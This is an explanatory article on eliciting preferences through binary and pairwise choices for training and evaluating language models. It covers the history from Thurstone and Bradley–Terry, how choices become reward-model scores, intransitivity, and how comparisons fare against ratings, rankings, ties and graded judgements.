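# Eliciting preferences through binary choices in AI feedback

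## What a binary choice asks, and where the method comes from

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers by asking questions or offering choices. The simplest way to do this is with a binary choice, a question with two possible answers. Companies that build chatbots collect binary choices from paid workers and ordinary users, and train their systems on the results. Researchers also give binary choices to the systems themselves to learn which options they tend to choose. These systems are language models, programs trained on a very large amount of text to produce a written response to a piece of text called a prompt.

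A binary choice asks a person to pick one of two options. The person might choose the better of two responses to a question about red wine on a carpet, where one says in two lines to blot, use cold water and not rub, and the other gives nine numbered steps and a warning about bleach. A new user of an assistant might pick which of two statements fits them, "I like a short answer and will ask if I want more" or "I like the whole answer at once". A traveller might read a single response about a train connection and press thumbs up or thumbs down.

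The carpet question and the question about short answers are pairwise comparisons, which offer two options to choose between. The thumb is a yes-or-no judgement of a single option. A forced choice is a pairwise comparison that doesn't allow a tie, "it depends" or a refusal.

All of these are easy for the person answering. There is no scale to learn, whereas a worker who rates responses from 1 to 7 must decide what a 5 means, apply that standard consistently all afternoon, and hope that colleagues do the same. Nobody has to give reasons either. The drawback is that the record includes neither the reason for the preference nor its strength. A choice made because the nine steps seemed absurd is recorded the same way as one made at random.

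A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating still relies on an implicit scale, though. The traveller has to decide how good is good enough for a thumbs up, and another traveller may set that threshold differently. In a pairwise comparison, the traveller judges the two options against each other and doesn't need to set a threshold.

### What an answer is evidence of

The same click can be evidence about quite different things, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

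The click is usually meant as evidence of a response's quality. An annotator, a person who judges responses for training or evaluation, compares the two carpet answers on behalf of everyone who might spill wine. The developer then uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score meant to predict which responses people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Sometimes the developer replaces the annotator with an AI judge, a language model that makes the comparison. For this purpose, the personal taste of any judge, human or AI, is noise to be averaged out.

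When someone chooses between the two statements about short and long answers, the click is evidence of what that person wants, and other people's clicks matter only as far as they help to guess it. *Choice Vectors* (Watson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports user studies of a similar forced-choice interface, built to fit a language model to its user. It suggests that this kind of personalisation can make giving feedback significantly less tiring.

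Researchers can also use a language model's choices to learn about the model itself, whereas an AI judge's choices are meant to evaluate responses. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the prompt contains two tasks and an instruction to choose one of them. The experimenters use many such choices to work out how strongly the model leans towards each task. The choices alone do not settle whether a steady lean towards some tasks is a "preference" in the human sense.

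The recorded answer doesn't show which of these it is. An annotator who hates exclamation marks may vote against a good response, and the vote will be recorded as a judgment of quality. The wording of the question and the later use of the answers distinguish the readings, so both are worth checking before anyone relies on the data.

### Measuring things that have no ruler

The practice of asking people for comparisons instead of numbers is about a century old. Louis Leon Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, taught his field's methods for measuring sensation, which at the time mostly involved lifting weights and reporting which felt heavier. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled that he found it more interesting to ask students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. An experimenter can check judgements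 of weight against a pair of scales, but seriousness has no physical measure, so any scale of it had to be built from the judgements themselves.

Thurstone tried this in 1927, in a study he describes in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. He took nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and printed all 171 possible pairs. He told 266 students to underline the more serious offence in each pair, even if the two seemed equal and they had to guess, which made it a forced choice in the strict sense. Nearly all the students complied, and no pair had more than five omissions.

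The method turns the students' underlinings into distances by measuring how much they disagree. If 90 per cent of the students call A worse than B, and only 55 per cent call B worse than C, then A and B lie further apart than B and C. No student gave a number or said how much worse anything was.

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in the same year, gives the general version. Thurstone assumed that an observer's impression of a thing shifts a little from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever of the two seems to have more of the quality at that moment. The choice between two handwriting samples of nearly equal merit will therefore change often, while the choice between a fine one and a dreadful one will hardly ever change. If an observer never wavered, the choices would show the order of the samples but not the distances between them, so the method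 depends on some inconsistency. The basic form of the law also assumes that the observer may not answer "equal".

Thurstone used the finished scale to calculate what share of the students should have called seduction worse than forgery. The calculation gave 83 per cent, and the actual share was 82. For other pairs it was off by as much as 8 or 9 points. Asked directly, 56 per cent of the students called homicide worse than rape, yet the scale, which also draws on how each offence compared with the other seventeen, ranked rape first. Thurstone allowed that this might be due to unreliable data. Even so, a score that summarises many comparisons can contradict the one a reader cares about.

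A larger difficulty was that the law describes one observer who repeats each comparison many times, while Thurstone had 266 observers who made each comparison once. He treated the group as a single observer whose judgments varied, and admitted that this was a weak point in the argument. In the later book, he thought the assumption defensible for many subjects but almost certainly wrong for others, such as food, since opinions of oysters could hardly be expected to cluster around an average. People who train language models on the pooled choices of many annotators face the same problem.

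### Tasting panels and the 1952 model

The next step came from taste testing. The statistician Ralph Bradley worked with tasters who already gave numerical scores, but the same number could mean different things. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) explained that one panel member spreads scores over the whole range, another stays within a small part of it, and a third uses a similar spread but gives higher scores. He quoted two other researchers who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples would shrink when they served a third, better one alongside.

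In a paired comparison, the taster decides which of two samples is better, so tasters don't have to agree on what a score of 6 means. Tasting fewer samples at a sitting also tires the palate less. Bradley acknowledged that an order hides the size of the differences even when people can judge it, and that the design becomes cumbersome with many items. He thought comparisons suited small, hard-to-detect differences, where a fine scoring scale may look more precise than the judgements behind it.

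Bradley and his colleague Milton Terry published their model for paired comparisons in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a number for its worth and uses any two items' numbers to calculate how likely a judge is to pick one over the other. Bradley (1982) noted in *Paired Comparisons* that it gives much the same results as Thurstone's model in practice, and that others had found it independently. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have been first, in 1929, when he applied it to chess players.

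In one of the 1952 examples, which Bradley reprinted, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge picked the pork from diet one in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second picked it in seven of ten. When the two judges' results are pooled, the diets look nearly level, with 8, 12 and 10 wins, and the statistical test for a difference between them finds almost no evidence of one. When the judges are analysed separately, most of the variation is disagreement between them. So few tastings prove little about pork, but they show how pooled scores can be nearly equal even when neither judge was indifferent.

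### Choices in economics

Economists had a theory of how much of a good people buy as prices change, but little theory of either-or choices, such as whether to take the car or the bus. Daniel McFadden, who set out to forecast travel in the early 1970s, recounted in Access Magazine how he built models of such choices by drawing on Thurstone and later work in the same line. Planners usually counted flows of trips between zones of a city, a method that could not easily be used to forecast travel on a railway that did not exist yet. McFadden instead modelled the traveller's choice. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15 per cent of trips to work. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent.

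He added that they had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. One lesson he drew was that forecasters of new products do better if they also ask people what they would choose in well-constructed hypothetical situations. In a choice experiment, the researcher does this by making up the options, varying the fare or the waiting time, and seeing what people pick.

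For some goods, people's preferences can only be studied by asking hypothetical questions. After the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, American regulators had to consider what an unspoilt coast is worth to people who will never visit it. Nobody buys or sells that, so there is no price or behaviour from which to infer its value. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, reviewed the use of surveys for this purpose for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. A survey can ask for the most a person would pay, or it can state the cost to each household and ask for a yes or a no, as in a local vote on a school bond. The panel recommended the yes-or-no format, as Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995) record in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*. This format is attractive because many people have voted on a tax, while few have a price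 in mind for a coastline.

But people can still answer an easy question inaccurately. Arrow and colleagues describe an experiment on protecting the flow of two Montana rivers, in which one sample said whether they would contribute and another could actually donate. Significantly more people were willing to give when the donation was hypothetical, but among those who were willing, the amounts hardly differed between the two samples. The exaggeration was therefore mainly in whether people said they would give, which is a reason for caution about yes-or-no answers to questions with nothing at stake.

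### Comparative judgement in schools

Examiners used to compare each script with a standard in their heads, which could shift, to decide whether this year's paper was as hard as last year's or whether two exam boards award the same grade for the same work. *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system* (Pollitt and Elliott, 2003) describes the method that replaced this and traces it to Thurstone. The same teams of examiners now compare two scripts at a time and say which shows evidence of higher value, and a statistical analysis places all the scripts on one scale. Examiners don't have to compare every possible pair. *Comparative Judgement*, an account of the method by the exam board AQA, likens this to ranking a crowd by height without standing every pair back to back.

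Alastair Pollitt then proposed replacing conventional marking entirely with comparisons in his conference paper *Let’s stop marking exams* (2004). *Summary of rank ordering and paired comparisons research*, from Cambridge Assessment, calls this a far more radical use than checking standards between exams already marked conventionally.

The usual case for the method, as given in *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021), is that people are "generally better at comparative than absolute judgement", a claim the paper credits to the psychologist Donald Laming. This is plausible, and advocates of binary choices for AI feedback can make the same argument. But there is a serious rival explanation for the good results. In a comparative exercise, several judges see each script and a statistical model combines their verdicts, while an ordinary script may get one mark from one person.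 *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* argues that ordinary marks do as well, and perhaps better, when they get the same number of judgements and the same statistical treatment. If so, much of the benefit comes from pooling judgements, and the comparison itself mainly saves time. A fair trial of binary choices against ratings has to use the same number of judgements for each, and should also measure how long they take.

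### The path of one answer

In the carpet example, a developer has the language model produce two responses to a prompt and shows them to an annotator side by side, preferably in random order. The annotator reads both, hesitates, and picks the shorter one.

The developer stores the prompt, the two responses and one bit, a single either-or value, which here records that the annotator chose the short response. A careful developer also stores the annotator's identity and the order in which the responses appeared on the screen. The data doesn't include the annotator's hesitation, or the reason for the choice unless somebody asked for it.

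A single binary choice isn't enough to produce a score. Thurstone had 266 answers for every pair of offences, so he could turn proportions into distances. A chatbot response is usually a new piece of text that only one or two people will ever compare with anything, which is too few to give a meaningful proportion. The reward model instead computes a preference score from the text of each response, and is trained so that differences between scores predict choices. During training, the choice of the short carpet answer over the long one shifts the scores slightly in the short answer's favour, and thousands of other comparisons shift them in various directions. If enough annotators picked the brief reply on enough household questions, brief replies to such questions will tend to score higher, including replies that no annotator has seen.

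In RLHF, the developer then uses those scores to train the language model, which becomes a little more likely to give a two-line answer to the next question about a stain. The developer could also have used the same bit to rank two competing models, by counting it as a win for the one that wrote the short answer. If the bit had come from the new user choosing between statements, it would have gone into a profile of that user and not changed the assistant for anyone else.

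## How choices become preference scores

Suppose ten annotators compare the two-line carpet answer with the nine-step one, and eight pick the short one. To turn those votes into a difference in score, a developer must assume why the other two disagreed. The usual assumption, which builds on Thurstone's idea of a shifting impression, is that each answer has a fixed hidden score, every judgement adds random noise to it, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. Economists call this a random utility model. The noise covers everything that varies from one judgement to the next, such as attention, mood or the memory of a bad experience with bleach.

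### Two curves for the noise

Thurstone assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In the simplest version of his law the noise is equally large for every option and independent between options, and the probability that a judge picks option i over option j is

P(i over j) = Φ(s_i − s_j)

s_i and s_j are the hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts the gap between them into a probability. The gap is measured in standard deviations, or the typical size, of the noise in the difference between the two options. Equal scores give each option a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a gap of one unit gives the higher-scoring option an 84 per cent chance.

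The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different S-shaped curve, the logistic:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

This version is easier to work with because the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The odds of i over j are therefore exp(s_i − s_j). Gaps add along a chain of options, so the odds multiply.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen ways to derive the Bradley–Terry formula. One, from 1955, assumes only that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Another keeps Thurstone's model but changes the distribution of the noise. If a judge's impression of an option is the average of many small stimuli, the noise is normal, as in Thurstone's version. If the impression is the strongest of those stimuli, the noise typically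 follows a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, which gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Using these models doesn't require believing either account of annotators, since Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits.

### Finding the scores that fit

Nobody observes the hidden scores, so the developer looks for the scores that would have made the votes most probable. The probability of the votes under a given set of scores is called the likelihood. For eight wins and two losses in a given order, it is p^8 × (1 − p)^2, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the short answer. A score gap of 1 gives a likelihood of 0.0059, and a gap of 2 gives 0.0051. The likelihood peaks at 0.0067 when the gap is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. At that gap, p is 80 per cent, the same as the short answer's share of the votes.

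With many options the developer multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded choices or, more conveniently, adds up their logarithms:

log-likelihood = sum over all choices of ln P(chosen option over rejected option)

A computer then adjusts all the scores together until this sum stops rising. Developers train reward models with the same formula, except that a neural network computes the scores from the text. Hamilton and colleagues note that at the peak, each option's expected number of wins under the Bradley–Terry model equals its actual number of wins.

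Suppose there are three carpet answers, A, B and C. A beats B in 8 of 10 choices, so their scores differ by ln 4, or 1.39. B beats C in 6 of 10, so their scores differ by ln 1.5, or 0.41. If C's score is set to 0, B scores 0.41 and A scores 1.79. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model predicts odds of 4 times 1.5, or 6 to 1, which means A should win 86 per cent of the time.

Thurstone's curve gives gaps of 0.84 and 0.25 for the same votes, and it also predicts 86 per cent. The two models' predictions differ noticeably only when choices are very lopsided. If A beat B 99 per cent of the time and B beat C 99 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model would predict odds of about 9,800 to 1 for A over C, and Thurstone's would predict about 600,000 to 1. Few collections of votes are large enough to show which prediction is right.

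*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna said where they would rather spend a semester abroad, choosing between six universities two at a time. With Stockholm set to 0, the Thurstone scores put London at 0.98 and Paris at 0.56, which implies that 66 per cent of students should prefer London to Paris. The actual share was also 66 per cent, counting "no preference" as half a vote for each side. In the middle of the scale, Barcelona scores higher than St. Gallen, 0.333 to 0.325, even though more students chose St. Gallen when comparing the two, 144 to 134. The gap in scores is far smaller than its margin of error, so it doesn't show which university students prefer, though a ranking would still place Barcelona above St. Gallen.

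### What the choices leave open

The formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every university's score doesn't change any prediction, so the analyst has to set the zero point by convention, either by giving one option a score of 0 or by making all the scores sum to 0. A score therefore can't show whether an option is any good. As Cattelan points out, two people can make the same choices even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

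The unit is arbitrary too, because it depends on how noisy the judgments are. If two groups of annotators value the carpet answers identically but one judges them with twice as much noise, that group's fitted gaps will be half as wide. A gap of 1.39 means that these judges, under these conditions, would split four to one, but it doesn't measure how much more useful the better answer is. An analyst who compares gaps between two groups may therefore be measuring how carefully each group read.

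Options can also be put on one scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Cattelan gives the example of two studies of drinks. With ratings, an analyst might pool the two studies. With pairwise comparisons, this works only if at least one drink appears in both, because otherwise adding 5 to every score in one study would not contradict any answer.

When annotators of chatbot data only compare responses to the same prompt, their choices don't determine how scores compare across prompts. A reward model might give 2.1 to an answer about a carpet stain and 1.4 to an answer about a train connection. These scores look comparable because they come from the same network, but no annotator chose between a carpet answer and a train answer. Adding the same amount to the score of every carpet answer wouldn't change any predicted choice between responses to the same prompt.

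When the votes are unanimous, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Suppose A beats B in all ten choices. The likelihood of this record is 0.62 with a gap of 3 and 0.94 with a gap of 5, and it keeps rising towards 1 as the gap grows. We can infer from ten identical votes that the gap is probably large, but not how large, which is why Thurstone's method also needed some inconsistency.

With many options, it can be harder to see that the scores have no finite estimates. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite scores: however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other. If a set of polished answers never loses to a set of clumsy ones, the distance between the sets has no finite estimate, even if the votes within each set are mixed.

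Analysts avoid this by adding a penalty that keeps the scores from growing too large. For a single pair, one common penalty is equivalent to adding half a win to each side. Ten wins out of ten then produce a gap of ln 21, about 3.0, while a hundred out of a hundred produce ln 201, about 5.3. Both records are unanimous, so the difference between these gaps reflects the number of votes and the choice of penalty, and analysts shouldn't interpret the larger gap as a stronger preference.

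### When no scores fit

Now suppose the developer also compares A with C, and A wins only 5 of 10. The vote between A and B requires a gap of 1.39, the vote between B and C requires 0.41, and the even split between A and C requires 0. But the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, which is 1.80, so no set of three scores reproduces all three results.

With only ten votes per pair, luck could account for part of the mismatch. If the same proportions held over thousands of votes, luck would no longer explain it, and the model would be wrong about these judges. This could happen, for example, if people compared A with B mainly on length, B with C on accuracy and A with C on tone.

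These votes break a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, as stated in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), if judges pick i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time, then they pick i over k with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two. A beat B 80 per cent of the time and B beat C 60 per cent, so A should beat C at least 80 per cent of the time.

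Every model based on score differences implies this rule, whatever the shape of its noise. These models have the form P(i over j) = F(s_i − s_j), where F is a rising curve that passes through 50 per cent at a gap of 0. If judges pick i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time, both gaps are zero or positive. The gap between i and k is their sum, so it is at least as wide as either. Because F rises, the probability of picking i over k is then at least as high as each of the other two probabilities. Replacing the logistic curve with the normal one, or with any other, therefore doesn't help the model fit the votes on A, B and C.

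Choices can also obey the rule without fitting the Bradley–Terry model. If A had beaten C 95 per cent of the time, strong stochastic transitivity would hold, but the model would still predict 86 per cent. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that score-difference models cover only a relatively small part of what the rule allows. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) describes looser rules. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires only that A's probability of beating C be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, here 60 per cent. The weak form requires only 50 per cent, so an even split between A and C just satisfies it.

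A full cycle, in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, breaks all of these rules. The choices of both people and language models can form such cycles. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains the model's limit by comparing the number of probabilities with the number of free scores. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n options, and each pair's probability could in principle take any value, but only n − 1 scores can vary once one is fixed at zero. Thurstone's nineteen offences had 171 probabilities and 18 free scores. Having so few free scores lets the model work with few answers per pair, but it also prevents the model from representing a cycle.

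### What a fit to a false model recovers

Given the contradictory votes on A, B and C, the software still maximizes the likelihood and reports a score for each answer. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what these scores mean. They drop the assumption that hidden scores exist and start from the data, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. The data determine how often one response beats another for a given prompt, and they ask how the fitted scores relate to those frequencies.

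Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. For each pair, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the predicted probability is from the true one, and it is zero only when they match. Training minimises the average divergence over all pairs, weighting each pair by how often it is compared in the data. If true scores exist, the average can reach zero, and training on enough data recovers the real preferences. If they don't, the result is a compromise that depends partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

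This can change the ranking of answers even when annotators' preferences stay the same, as with the three carpet answers. With ten votes on each pair, the best fit puts A at 0.69, C at 0.14 and B at 0, so C ranks above B even though B won 6 of their 10 direct comparisons. If the developer instead collects a hundred votes on A against B and a hundred on B against C, but still only ten on A against C, and the proportions stay the same, B moves above C. The best fit then predicts that B beats C 57 per cent of the time.

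*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) instead uses a least-squares fit to the log-odds that gives every pair equal weight, however often it was compared. For the ten-vote data, this widens the gap between A and B from 0.69 to 0.79. Both methods estimate the same scores when the Bradley–Terry model holds, so a large disagreement between them on plentiful data suggests that the model doesn't hold.

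The weighting also means that pairs rarely compared in the data have little influence on the scores. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. When connectivity is low, two reward models can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree about the responses that matter later. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82 per cent of the time. The model trained on SHP came next, at 78 per cent. SHP had the highest connectivity to the test data but the smallest gaps between scores. Two datasets that concentrate on safety had larger gaps but much lower connectivity, and the models trained on them were right 74 and 75 per cent of the time. The result fits the theory, but four datasets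 are too few to establish a general pattern.

Some disagreements between the votes and the Bradley–Terry model do not affect the scores, because the scores depend only on how often each pair was compared and how many times each option won in total. The table gives two sets of votes on A, B and C, each with 13 wins for A, 8 for B and 9 for C.

| Comparison | Original votes | Alternative votes | Fitted probability, both cases |
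|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 67% |
| B over C | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 47% |
| A over C | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 63% |

The alternative votes are close to what the model predicts, and the original votes are not. The two sets of votes differ by a cycle of two extra wins for A over B, two for B over C and two for C over A. Each answer gains two wins and loses two, so its total wins and its score are the same in both sets.

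Pukdee and colleagues used the same construction in an experiment. They generated artificial preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model, then made a second version by shifting the preferences in cycles of three responses (toward A over B, B over C, and C over A). They trained on samples of 128 to 131,072 comparisons from each version, and in both cases the learned scores approached the same target. As the data grew, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the preferences that followed the model and from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered ones. The theory implies that part of the error on the altered preferences would remain however much data they added. They built the altered preferences to leave the target unchanged, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but does not show how common it is in real data.

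*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) argues that fitting a transitive model to cyclic data distorts the ranking, and that the distortion is worst when outcomes are recorded only as wins and losses. It proposes estimating the cycles alongside the scores, which requires enough votes on individual pairs to detect them.

Developers can also ask whether their way of collecting data makes a Bradley–Terry fit plausible. Pukdee and colleagues prove that suitable scores always exist if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. A response's score is then the logarithm of how much more common it is among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. This score describes the two sources and doesn't require anyone to have a hidden impression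 of the response. The condition fails when somebody makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, and such strong dependence is a reason to suspect that the model doesn't fit. However, dependence is hard to test for in long texts. Developers can check the fit more directly by setting aside some repeated votes on the same pairs and comparing the vote shares with the fitted probabilities. Even scores that have stabilized as the data grew may still be wrong about individual pairs.

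## What one binary answer tells compared with a rating, a ranking or a graded choice

An annotator comparing two carpet answers could rate each from 1 to 7, say that the short one is "much better", or rank it among several others, instead of just picking the better one. These judgments can give the developer more information about the hidden scores. But people use scales differently and answer detailed questions less consistently, so some of the extra detail is noise, and studies disagree about how much.

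### What each format records

A simple way to compare formats is to count the answers each one allows. A question with N possible answers gives at most log₂ N bits of information.

| Question | Possible answers | Most bits per question |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses is better? | 2 | 1.0 |
| Which is better, or are they tied? | 3 | 1.6 |
| Which is better, and how strongly, on a seven-level scale? | 7 | 2.8 |
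| How good is this one response, from 1 to 7? | 7 | 2.8 |
| Which of four responses is best, and which is worst? | 12 | 3.6 |
| What is the order of these four responses? | 24 | 4.6 |

People reach these limits only if they use every answer equally often and give the same answer each time they judge the same item. An annotator who rates almost everything 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale conveys about one bit per rating.

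Only a rating can show that both carpet answers are poor, because even a graded comparison records only which answer is preferred and by how much. Thumbs up and thumbs down form a two-level rating scale, and developers can train on those labels too.

A full ranking of four responses settles all six pairs among them. In best–worst scaling, the rater picks only the best and the worst. Picking the best settles three pairs, because it beats each of the others, and picking the worst settles two more, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. The share of pairs settled this way falls as the list grows, to 13 of 28 with eight responses.

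Five pairs settled this way give less information than five separate comparisons because they all come from one reading of the four responses. An annotator who misjudges the best response gets up to three pairs wrong at once. A ranking also can't record intransitive preferences, whereas six separate comparisons could reveal a cycle among three of the responses.

### Ties

Thurstone made people guess, but a developer can let annotators answer "about the same". Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, cite three early models that allow ties, from 1960, 1967 and 1970. A common approach assumes that a judge reports a tie whenever the noisy difference between two impressions is smaller than some threshold. If we add a threshold of 0.5 to the Bradley–Terry model, two options tie 24 per cent of the time when their scores are equal, 20 per cent when the scores differ by 1 and 5 per cent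 when they differ by 3. A tie from one annotator is therefore evidence that two scores are close, whereas with forced choices the developer needs many votes on the same pair to see an even split.

The result also depends on how the developer treats ties. Say 100 people compare two carpet answers, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 call it a tie. If the developer discards the ties, A wins 75 per cent of the remaining votes and the fitted gap is 1.10. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, A wins 60 per cent and the gap is 0.41.

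A forced choice would make the other 60 people pick. Some of them may have a faint preference that the tie button let them ignore, and forcing them would bring it out. Others might just take the response on the left, which is position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it stands in the question. People also use the tie button both for "equally good" and for "I can't tell", which are different things to learn from. (Neutral answers from a language model are harder still to interpret.)

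### Scoring and comparing the same things

The argument that ratings are at least as informative as comparisons assumes that people compare two things by first scoring each one. Under that assumption, scores of 6 and 4 show which response an annotator prefers and by how much, while a comparison shows only which one is preferred. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that converting data into a coarser form never adds information.

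Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), with seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to compare the same items in pairs. In the distance task, for example, one group estimated how far apart two American cities were, and the other said which of two pairs was farther apart. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons, counted equal numbers as half an error, and checked both sets of comparisons against the truth. Product taglines and the relevance of search results have no true answer, so for those two tasks the "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other.

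| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
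| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in every task, which is good evidence that people don't compare by scoring and subtracting. But the advantage varied a lot between tasks. Workers who estimated distances did barely better than chance, probably because many people know that one city is farther away than another but can't estimate the mileage. The advantage was only 2 percentage points for taglines and 5 for search results, the two tasks most like an annotator's work.

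*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) applies a similar check to feedback on language models' responses. It converts the ratings of two responses into "response 1", "response 2" or "equal", and counts the pair as consistent only if this result exactly matches the direct comparison of the same two responses.

This measure counts annotators as inconsistent if they give both carpet answers a 5 and then pick the short one in a direct comparison, even though the scale may have been too coarse to show a small preference. If a quarter of all pairs had equal ratings and annotators always chose a side when comparing, consistency could not exceed 75 per cent. To interpret a low figure, we would also need to know how often annotators give the same answer when asked the same question twice in the same format.

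### How much noise a comparison can carry

Fewer errors per answer don't settle the matter, because a rating can also show how far apart two options are. Shah and colleagues therefore compared two models of how people answer:

rating of option i = w_i + noise with standard deviation σ_c

comparison of i and j = the sign of (w_i − w_j + noise with standard deviation σ_o)

Here w_i is the true score of option i. There are d options and n answers, spread evenly over the options or over the pairs. Shah and colleagues asked how large the average squared error per option would be if the analyst used the best possible method and faced the least favourable scores. For ratings, the answer is exactly dσ_c²/n. For comparisons, they proved that it lies between

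0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n, where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o))

Every score must lie between −B and B, so κ is the chance that the best possible option beats the worst, multiplied by the chance that it loses. κ gets small when the best option almost always wins.

Both errors are proportional to d/n, so neither collecting more answers nor adding options changes which format is better. That depends only on the two noise levels and the range of scores. A longer paper from the same group, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reaches the same conclusion with a condition of the same form. Comparisons are better if σ_c² exceeds a certain multiple of σ_o², and ratings are better if it is below a certain smaller multiple.

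The bounds in the 2014 theorem are too loose to use as a decision rule. With B = 1 and σ_o = 2, they guarantee that comparisons do better only if ratings are about 17 times as noisy as comparisons, and that ratings do better only if they have about a hundredth of the noise of comparisons. Nearly every real case falls between those two noise levels.

A rougher but more useful calculation compares the two methods on a single pair. Rating each option once gives an estimate of the gap with variance 2σ_c², or a precision (one divided by the variance) of 0.5/σ_c². If the options are about equally good, each comparison adds a precision of 0.64/σ_o². The match is fair because both methods require the annotator to read two responses. Comparisons are more precise if σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c.

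If annotators compared responses by silently rating both and subtracting, σ_o would be 1.41 times σ_c and ratings would be more informative, as the data-processing argument predicts. Comparisons are more informative only when people compare more accurately than that. A developer also gets the most from binary choices when the responses are close in quality. When the true gap is twice σ_o, the 0.64 falls to 0.13, and comparisons are more informative than ratings only if their noise is at most about half as large.

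Shah and colleagues also estimated scores from their own data for the three tasks that had true answers and suitable pairs. They drew five workers at random from each group, fitted the matching model and compared the results with the truth, repeating this 100 times. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. For piano notes it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with ratings, and for spelling mistakes it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with ratings. The differences for piano notes and spelling are small next to the variation between draws, so only the difference for distances is clear. Comparisons gave a better order in all three tasks, including spelling, where the correlation with the true ranking was 0.277 with comparisons and 0.129 with ratings. A developer who only needs to know which responses are better may therefore prefer comparisons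 even where ratings estimate the scores about as well.

They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers, estimating the noise in each, and then choosing. This is harder for chatbot responses, which often have no known answer to check against.

### When stated strength is only noise

A graded comparison records how strongly a user prefers one item to another, which a binary choice leaves out. Xu and colleagues prove that, in their model, discarding these strengths gives a more accurate ranking once there are enough answers. With only two answers, the strengths can change the result. In their example, one user strongly prefers item 1 and another slightly prefers item 2, so the binary choices cancel out, while the graded answers favour item 1.

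In the model, an answer k runs from 1 to K for weaker to stronger preferences for the first option, and from −1 to −K for the second. If γ is the gap between the two scores, then

P(k) is proportional to exp(φ(γ) + ψ(k)) for positive k, and to exp(−φ(γ) + ψ(k)) for negative k

The link function φ uses the gap between the two responses to determine how likely the annotator is to favour each one. The function ψ sets how common each strength of preference is, and it has the same value for k and −k. The gap therefore affects only the direction of the answer. An annotator is as likely to answer "much better" when the two responses are nearly equal as when one is fine and the other dreadful, and as likely to do so when picking the wrong response as when picking the right one.

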